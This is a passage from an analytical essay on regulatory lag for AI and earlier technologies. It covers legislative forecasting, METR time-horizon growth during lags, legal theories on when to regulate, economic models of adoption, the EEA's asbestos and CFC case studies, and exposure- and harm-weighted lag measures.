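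A bill may never get past the first stage. Even if the next Congress passed the SAFE AI Act on its first day, 3 January 2027, and the president signed it at once, most of its measures would not apply until July 2028. That date is a useful lower limit but not an expected date, because the bill may well fail. A good forecast would give the chance of passage separately from the timing if it passes.

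### Forecasters and prediction markets

Forecasters can also weigh facts that no dataset contains, such as a committee chair's dislike of a bill. The first step is to write a question that will have an undisputed answer, such as "Will a federal law that requires developers to test frontier models before release be in force by 31 December 2028?" Several people then give probabilities independently, someone combines them (the median is a reasonable start), and the group updates them as news arrives. Afterwards, each forecast gets a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 20% for a law that passes scores 0.64.

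There is good evidence that people can forecast political events over short periods. In tournaments run for the American intelligence agencies from 2011 to 2015, Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues found that some people were consistently more accurate than others, and that combining forecasts improved accuracy. But most of the questions closed within a year, and many regulatory lags last several years.

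In a prediction market, people trade a contract that pays $1 if the event happens, so a price of 20 cents suggests a chance of roughly 20%. These prices are especially unreliable for distant or unlikely laws. Suppose a contract on a law passing within a year costs 3 cents, and a trader is sure the law will fail. Betting against it costs 97 cents and earns 3 cents, about 3%, which is less than a savings account may pay. Unless the market pays interest on the stake, traders have little reason to push the price down to zero. Few people trade questions about obscure regulations, so a single buyer can also move the price.

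### How laws spread, and which bills pass

Researchers have more data on American states than on national governments, because 50 legislatures face similar choices every year. In 1990 Frances Stokes Berry and William Berry used event-history analysis to study when states adopted lotteries. Their data had one entry per state for each year until the state adopted a lottery, and their model estimated the chance of adoption in each of those years. States were more likely to adopt a lottery in an election year, when their finances were weak, and when more of their neighbours already had one.

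In simplified form, if *p* is the chance that a state adopts a law this year and *n* is the number of neighbours that already have it,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × n + other factors

Suppose a government has a 5% chance a year of adopting a rule when none of its neighbours has, and each neighbour that has adopted it multiplies the odds by 1.5. With three such neighbours, the chance rises to 15% a year. Over five years, if nothing else changes, the chance of adoption is 56% instead of 23%.

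The model can forecast how long the later states will take, but it is little help in predicting when the first will act. California's law requiring companies to tell people about data breaches took effect in July 2003. More than 40 states had a similar law by the end of 2008, but the last two, South Dakota and Alabama, didn't pass theirs until 2018. Geography may also matter less for AI, since California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on frontier models but share no borders with one another. Bruce Desmarais, Jeffrey Harden and Frederick Boehmke used the history of more than 180 policies to infer which states tend to follow which others, whether or not they are neighbors.

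These studies mostly cover policies that many states eventually adopted, so a new law is likely to spread more slowly than the studies suggest. Congress could also stop the spread by overriding state law, and no model based on neighbouring states would predict that.

Other models forecast whether a bill will pass. John Nay trained one on the text of bills in Congress and on context such as whether the sponsor belonged to the majority party, and tested it on later Congresses. Of the nearly 70,000 bills introduced from 2001 to 2015, 2,513 became law, about 3.6%. When a bill was introduced, context predicted the outcome better than the text did. Later, the newest version of the text predicted it better than context, and using both always worked best.

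Only 3.6% of bills pass, so a program that always predicts failure is right 96.4% of the time. A useful model has to beat giving every bill a 3.6% chance, which has an average Brier score of about 0.035. It also has to follow ideas from one bill to another, since Congress often puts the text of a failed bill into a larger one. The National AI Initiative Act, for example, became law in January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill.

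An AI provision can also be removed from a bill before it passes, so a forecast that the bill will become law doesn't show whether the provision will. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have blocked most state AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision on 1 July, and the president signed the rest of the bill three days later.

### How have earlier forecasts turned out?

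Nobody seems to have published a large, scored record of forecasts about AI legislation. The better-known predictions were mostly too optimistic about speed. After proposing the AI Act in April 2021, the European Commission thought the rules could apply to companies in the second half of 2024 at the earliest. The first bans applied in February 2025, and the main high-risk duties are now due in December 2027, more than three years after the Commission's earliest date. That date was a lower limit, though readers could easily have mistaken it for a best guess.

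In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, hoped for AI legislation within months rather than years. President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which covers sexual deepfakes, 23 months later, and there was still no federal law on frontier models in early December 2026. The forecast in the 2013 notes, that serious American rules on high-frequency trading were years away, did better, but whether it was right depends on which rules count as serious. The SEC adopted standards for the exchanges' computer systems in November 2014, but it did not adopt a rule requiring many high-frequency trading firms to join FINRA until 2023.

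Official deadlines also make poor forecasts. A 1985 study by two environmental research groups found that the Environmental Protection Agency had met only 14% of the deadlines Congress set for it. The law firm Davis Polk found that regulators had met about 38% of the 279 rulemaking deadlines that had passed by July 2013 under the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform of 2010. The FAA missed all four deadlines for its rule on long-distance drone flights.

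Agencies meet deadlines more reliably when they only have to write an internal report or issue an order they control alone. In July 2024 the White House announced that agencies had finished on time every task due in the first 270 days of President Biden's AI order. This was the administration's own assessment, and a Stanford team had earlier found public evidence of implementation for fewer than 40% of the requirements in three previous American AI measures. Still, CISA took only eight of the 30 days it had for its 2026 directive. A forecaster might reasonably expect an agency to meet a deadline for an internal order, but should treat the deadline for a contested public rule as close to the earliest date it could be issued.

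### Measuring a lag in capability growth

A lag in months doesn't show how much the technology changed in the meantime. If a measure of capability doubles every *d* months, then over a lag of *L* months it grows by a factor of

2^(L/d)

The exponent is the number of doublings. The EU's duties for general-purpose AI took effect about 32 months after ChatGPT's release. If the doubling time is seven months, that lag contains about 4.6 doublings, a 24-fold rise. If the doubling time is four months, it contains eight doublings, a 256-fold rise.

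The usual measure for AI is the time horizon. AISI gives it for an 80% success rate, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives it for both 50% and 80%. METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

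| Length of lag | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3.6 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8.5 months (China's generative AI rules) | 2.3-fold | 4.4-fold | 5.1-fold |
| 32 months (EU general-purpose duties) | 24-fold | 256-fold | 474-fold |
| 48 months (four years without a US frontier law) | 116-fold | 4,096-fold | about 10,300-fold |

The table shows what would happen if a new lag of each length began now and the trend held. Small errors in the doubling time greatly change the projected growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete METR's tasks and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. Even a 10% change either way in a doubling time of 3.6 months would turn 474-fold growth into anything from about 270-fold to 940-fold.

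The horizons are much less certain, and a systematic error in the human task times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This matters less for the formula, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount cancels out when one horizon is divided by another. The error wouldn't cancel if METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check whether it had.

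The doubling time is also hard to predict. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, expected the longest horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance of more than about 40. By March she thought this forecast was much too low, because a new model had reached roughly 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The 12-hour estimate was itself uncertain, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The working week in METR's November update is about 40 hours, near the high end of Cotra's January forecast, although METR had changed its tasks by then.

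For a lag that has already ended, comparing measured horizons is better than assuming a constant trend. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, which was released five days after the EU's duties took effect. Its original estimates were about 36 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model family behind ChatGPT at its launch, and five minutes for GPT-4, which came out three and a half months after ChatGPT. The horizon therefore grew about 230-fold from GPT-3.5 and about 27-fold from GPT-4. Moving T0 from ChatGPT's launch to GPT-4's release shortens the lag by about a tenth but reduces the measured growth by a factor of about eight.

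A tenfold increase in task length doesn't always mean the same improvement either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The EU's lag included the easy stretch, so the 230-fold growth in task length over that period probably overstates how much the models improved.

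METR's measure also leaves out most kinds of work. Its tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. The human times come from people new to the project, who take longer than someone who already knows it. Faisal reports that the new update adds some tasks that require judgement, such as designing an AI test that METR could use, and that no model did this well enough. But these tasks are few, and most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

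*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend with data on real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam got those estimates by converting scores from another index, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the chart implied. If the horizon for real work doubled once a year, it would grow about sixfold during a 32-month lag, instead of 474-fold.

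## Does a long lag mean that governance has failed?

Many long lags do little harm, and how much a technology changes during a lag matters only if the lag does harm. Bennett Moses (2003) points out in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* that most new technology needs no new law. Killing someone with a newly invented device is still murder, and drivers of the latest car follow the same rules of the road as other drivers.

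Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, gives the electric can opener as another example. She also objects to describing law and technology as being in a race, because that assumes each has a measurable stage of progress. Her criticism applies mainly to claims that "the law" as a whole is falling behind. The lag between two dated events can be measured without the race metaphor, but her work does affect which events belong in a dataset.

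### Four legal problems and how they end

Bennett Moses sorts the legal problems that technology can cause into four kinds. People may want a special law to restrict or encourage the technology. They may be unsure how existing law applies to it. An existing rule may cover too much or too little. A rule may also be obsolete because the facts that justified it have changed.

| Problem | Example | What ended it |
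| --- | --- | --- |
| No special law | British clinics could create embryos outside the body without a licence | Licensing system, 1991 |
| Uncertainty | Nobody knew whether acceptance of a contract by telex followed the rule for telephone calls or the one for letters | English court ruling, 1955 |
| Rule too narrow | Australian copyright law did not mention computer programs | Amendment, 1984 |
| Obsolete rule | Landowners owned the air "up to the heavens", so every balloon flight might be a trespass | English court ruling, 1815 |

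A dataset that counts only statutes and regulations would list the telex and balloon cases as right-censored, meaning still without a response, although courts dealt with them long ago. Public telex networks opened in the 1930s, so the telex lag was about 20 years. That lag is a poor measure of how fast the courts worked, because the question first reached judges in 1955.

Narrowing an overbroad rule can take as long as filling a gap in the law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act became too broad in October 1996, when Congress extended it to most private computers. Gregory Dickinson recounts in *Law Proofing the Future* that the act's ban on exceeding "authorized access" was so vague that it arguably made a criminal of any employee who checked social media at work against company policy. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in June 2021, in the case of a police officer who had looked up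 a number plate for private reasons. A study that measures lag only up to the first binding rule would miss these 24 years and eight months of overreach.

This suggests two rules for choosing cases. The sample should include only technologies that let people do something new, since otherwise it would fill with products like can openers, whose lags never end. Researchers should also decide which of the four problems each technology raised before they look up what the government did. But these rules require the kind of judgment that made Ogburn's start dates disputable.

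Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science, technology and law at Harvard University, makes a more fundamental objection. Since *Science at the Bar* (1995) she has argued that law and technology shape each other, so there is never a period when a technology exists without law. In June 1980, for example, the US Supreme Court ruled that an inventor could patent a genetically engineered bacterium. Stanford received its first patent on recombinant DNA that December. The lag in biotechnology rules for industry lasted until 1986, but in the meantime patent law was helping to attract investors to the field.

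If Jasanoff is right, T0 depends partly on the law. Claude 3 Opus, for example, reached Anthropic's web app in the EU 71 days late. If data protection law caused the delay, counting from the European launch would let that law shorten the measured lag for another. A comparison of governments should therefore use the same start date for all of them and record which laws already applied on that date, including those that helped the technology. Lags can still be measured under Jasanoff's argument, because a specific rule has a specific date, but it would be wrong to describe the time before the rule as lawless.

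### The case for waiting

Dickinson thinks legislators should rarely write laws for particular technologies, and gives two main reasons. The first is that legislators know too little. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he argues that the knowledge they need is scattered among millions of people, many of whom don't know their own preferences until they have to choose. As an example, he says scientists still disagree about moderate drinking after at least a century of interest in the question.

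The alcohol example is a weak argument for waiting, because waiting helps only when the missing information is likely to arrive, and a century of waiting didn't settle the matter. The example supports never making such a rule more than making one later.

Dickinson's second reason is that large companies shape early rules to suit themselves. In 2018 a property developer funded a California ballot initiative on privacy. Legislators hurriedly passed their own privacy act to head it off, and industry lobbyists softened the act's terms. The state's attorney general later estimated that small firms would probably bear a disproportionate share of the compliance costs. The small social network Bluesky withdrew from Mississippi rather than check its users' ages under a 2024 law.

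These cases show that rules can favour big companies, but they don't show that later rules would favour them less. The leading companies may well be richer and better connected after ten years without a rule, which is half of Collingridge's dilemma. Dickinson also accepts that California's act gave people meaningful new rights.

Thierer (2022), in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, worries more that early mistakes will become permanent. He cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that 68% of US federal regulations had never been updated and 17% had been updated only once. He prefers soft law because it is easier to revise.

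The Deloitte figure doesn't show how many of those regulations needed an update, since a rule that works can stay as it is. Soft law can also become outdated. The voluntary American guidance on DNA orders went 13 years without an update, while TSA rewrote its binding pipeline directive after one year.

Thierer accepts early action in some cases. He thinks precautionary limits are most justified when the harm would be, for example, highly probable, irreversible or catastrophic. His disagreement with advocates of early action is therefore much smaller than it first appears, at least in principle.

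### Models of when to act

Economists have tried to work out how fast a risky technology should spread while people are still learning whether it is dangerous. In the model of Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, each industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to be harmful, which they call a disaster, and some industries would then be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. If μ₀ is the initial probability and λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would reveal itself, the probability after *t* years is

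μ(t) = μ₀e^(−λt) / (μ₀e^(−λt) + 1 − μ₀)

In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance of disaster, which would take 20 years on average to appear (λ = 0.05). After 20 years without a disaster, the probability falls to 8.4%, and after 40 it falls to 3.3%. They also assume that half the industries using the technology would be unable to stop using it, and that the yearly damage would be one to five times what those industries produce.

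If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, it is best for full adoption across industries to take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60. With the same numbers, the paper's formula implies that even the safest industry should wait about 18 years at the 2.6% rate and nine at the 3.8% rate.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that improves faster takes longer to spread fully, for two reasons. First, they assume that the damage grows with the technology's power. Second, they use a discount rate, the rate at which the value of future income is reduced, of 4% a year. Improvement of 3.8% a year almost cancels this out, so distant benefits are worth nearly as much as early ones and delay loses little of their value. The 60-year figure therefore depends heavily on these two rates being close. Acemoglu and Lensman say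 that the true values are hugely uncertain. When they assume that the damage is smaller than the benefits, faster improvement speeds up adoption.

Dickinson wants legislators to wait while people use the technology, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman want users to wait. Companies won't wait long enough on their own, because they bear only part of the damage, so a government would have to act early. One policy that helps in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is to ban the technology until a set date in the industries where it could do the most harm, while letting other industries use it. The lag before such a ban would have to be zero or negative.

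Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that conclusions depend heavily on how society is assumed to learn about harm. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger as time passes, even if nobody uses the technology, whereas Gans assumes that people discover harm only through use.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose full use of a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, and there is a 30% chance that it also causes damage of 4 in each period. Full use in the first period reveals whether the technology is harmful. The second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first.

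- The expected result of the first period is 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2.
- If people can stop using the technology, they continue only if it is safe. The second period is then worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.63, and the total is 0.43.
- If they can't stop, the second period is worth 0.9 × (−0.2) = −0.18, and the total is −0.38.

With these odds, the technology is worth trying only if people can reverse the decision. The example also assumes that any harm appears before the first period ends. If the harm is a disease that takes 30 years to develop, the first period ends with no sign of it, and people keep using the technology because it seems safe.

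Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both ways of learning. They assume that nobody can scale the technology back, and that its developer may gain more from success or lose less from failure than everyone else. The regulator doesn't know exactly what the developer knows or wants. The policy with the best guaranteed result caps how far the technology can grow in each period, and the regulator adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. Of the policies with that guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

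The cap depends on a regulator who can measure the technology's scale and change the limit in every period. An agency as slow as OSHA could set only a fixed cap. A short response lag is therefore valuable even to someone who wants to wait for evidence, because waiting is less risky if the government can act quickly afterwards.

### Warnings that governments ignored

The strongest historical case against waiting comes from the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). Its case studies cover 14 hazards, including asbestos, the ozone-destroying gases called CFCs, and antibiotics in animal feed.

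Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, warned about asbestos dust in 1898. Britain's first asbestos regulations took effect in 1932, but they covered only some kinds of work. Britain banned the last common type, white asbestos, in 1999, and the EU's ban applied in full from 2005. Because Deane worked for the government, her report could be both the first warning and T1, in which case the recognition lag is zero and the century that followed was all response lag.

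However, people knew much less in 1898 than the phrase "a century of inaction" implies. The European Environment Agency treats the link between asbestos and mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, as unknown before 1959, and the risks of asbestos as well understood only from 1965. The lag to Britain's final ban is 101 years if counted from Deane's warning, 40 from 1959 and 34 from 1965. Even a 34-year lag is hard to defend, because the basic evidence was already available by 1965.

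Governments dealt with CFCs faster. Chemists warned in 1974 that the gases could destroy the ozone layer. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in the late 1970s, and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits the gases, took effect in January 1989, about 14 and a half years after the warning. The harm continued long after the rules because the gases stay in the atmosphere for decades. In 2001 the European Environment Agency expected thousands of extra skin cancers over the next 50 years.

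Governments responded differently to the same evidence about antibiotics in animal feed. In 1969 a British committee warned that feeding antibiotics to livestock to make them grow faster could spread resistant bacteria. Britain soon restricted a few of the drugs. Sweden banned the practice in 1986, but the EU did not complete its ban until 2006. The agency believed that a lack of political will delayed action in the 14 cases it studied more than a lack of trusted information did.

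The obvious objection is that the agency chose these 14 "well-known hazards" because the warnings had proved right. If experts issued 20 serious warnings over the century and 14 were right, governments should have acted on nearly all of them. If experts issued 1,400 and only 14 were right, acting on every one would have meant about 100 mistaken rules for each correct one.

Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner, writing in the agency's second volume in 2013, looked for cases in which a government had regulated as a precaution against a danger that later proved not to exist. They found 88 alleged cases and accepted only four: the American swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976, limits on the sweetener saccharin, limits on food irradiation, and a response to a maize disease. They judged that the others were real risks, were still unresolved, had never led to regulation, or involved trading one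 risk for another.

Four out of 88 is not an error rate for early regulation, because the 88 were cases that critics had complained about, and the ones that Hansen and Tickner called unresolved may yet turn out to be false alarms. Their list also can't include losses that nobody noticed. Dickinson observes that when a regulator wrongly delays a good drug, nobody can identify the patients the drug would have saved. *Late lessons* covers cases where inaction did visible harm, and much of the harm from excessive caution is invisible, so neither side of the debate has a fair sample.

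Responding to the four false alarms also had drawbacks. For example, American health workers vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and officials stopped the campaign after some recipients developed a rare paralysing illness.

### Which lags are costly?

The two sides come closest on how much proof to demand. The European Environment Agency accepts that excessive precaution is expensive, and argues that the proof required should depend on the costs of being wrong in either direction. In its simplest form, a government should act when

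*p* > *C* / *H*

where *p* is the probability that the danger is real, *C* is the cost of the rule and *H* is the harm it would prevent if the danger is real. If a rule costs £10 million and could prevent £1 billion of harm, a 1% chance is enough. If it could prevent only £20 million, the government needs a probability above 50%. When waiting is likely to bring better evidence and any harm in the meantime is reversible, the threshold should be higher.

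Asbestos is a difficult case for Dickinson's preference for general law and the courts. In 1973 a US appeals court held manufacturers liable to Clarence Borel, an insulation worker whom they hadn't warned about the dust. The ruling opened the way for many other claims, but it came 75 years after Deane's warning and three years after Borel died. A lawsuit can compensate a family and deter future negligence, but it works poorly when the disease appears decades after the exposure.

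The telex case supports Dickinson. A court could settle the question in one ruling, and at worst the delay probably cost a few businesses money on a contract. The table compares these lags with others on the most important facts.

| Capability | Can people undo the harm? | How fast can it spread? | Worst plausible outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contracts by telex | Yes, with compensation | Over decades | Some lost business |
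| Asbestos | No, the diseases are incurable | Over decades | Very many deaths |
| CFCs | Only over decades | Over decades | Worldwide damage to the ozone layer |
| Devices with shared passwords | Mostly, by updating or replacing them | Over a few years | Failure of essential services |
| AI models that anyone can download | The developer can't recall the copies | Within days | Depends on the model, possibly mass casualties |

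Reversibility matters most when evidence is likely to arrive late, because the evidence is useful only if people can still change course. The faster a technology spreads, the more damage can accumulate before it arrives. The severity of the worst case determines whether a small probability of it is enough to justify a rule. A downloadable AI model spreads quickly and is hard to recall, but a long lag would still do little harm if the worst the model could do was write poor essays.

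We have to judge a lag by what people knew at the time. The feared accidents with recombinant DNA didn't happen, so the 12 years and seven months that industry went without a federal policy seem to have done little harm. But nobody could be sure in 1974 that the delay would be harmless, so it may still have been a bad risk to take.

### Weighting the lag by harm

A lag measured in years does not reflect whether a technology has a thousand users or a billion. The simplest correction is an exposure-weighted lag, which adds up the number of people exposed in each year without a rule. Calculating it requires only the lag's start and end dates and a record of how many people used the technology each year.

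Weighting lag by exposure would change the comparison between China and the EU. The EU's lag after ChatGPT's release was nearly four times as long as China's. But OpenAI never offered ChatGPT in China, and Baidu opened its rival, Ernie Bot, to the general public 16 days after China's rules took effect. Far fewer people in China were using chatbots before there was a rule, so the exposure-weighted gap is probably much wider than the gap in days.

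A harm-weighted lag also estimates what the rule would have prevented:

harm-weighted lag = sum over the years of (*N* × *r* × *e*)

Here *N* is the number of people exposed that year, *r* is the yearly harm per person, and *e* is the share of the harm that the rule would have prevented. Suppose one technology has 10,000 users, kills one in 10,000 of them a year, and goes without a rule for 20 years. Another has 100 million users, kills one in a million of them a year, and goes without a rule for two years. If a rule would have prevented half the deaths in each case, the 20-year lag led to 10 preventable deaths and the two-year lag led to 100.

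By this measure, shortening a lag also matters more when a technology spreads quickly. If exposure is constant, shortening a five-year lag by a year prevents a fifth of the harm. If exposure doubles every year, the five years contribute 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units of harm, so removing the last year prevents 16/31 of the total, or just over half.

Analysts should assign harm to the year of exposure, not the year it appears. Two decades after Britain banned asbestos in 1999, more than 2,000 people a year there were still dying of mesothelioma, mostly because of asbestos they had breathed in before the ban. Counting those deaths by year of death would make the ban look useless and understate the harm done by the delay before it.

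Rare disasters need a separate entry in an estimate of the harm from lag. Suppose a technology has a one in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills a million people, and a rule would cut that chance by a tenth. Each year of lag then causes 100 deaths on average, but there is a 99% chance that a ten-year lag passes with no accident, so a count of recorded deaths would almost always be zero. The estimated probability may be wrong by a factor of ten or more, so it is better to report the expected deaths as a range than to add them to the recorded harm.

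A full account would also subtract the rule's costs over the same years, including the benefits people would have lost. Both sides then have to be in the same unit, usually money, which means putting a price on a life. A negative result would mean that waiting was better.

For most AI harms, *r* and *e* are still guesses. Incident databases rarely record how many people used a system, and few AI rules have been in force long enough for anyone to estimate what they prevent. The exposure-weighted lag is more practical for now, if companies publish user numbers for each country.
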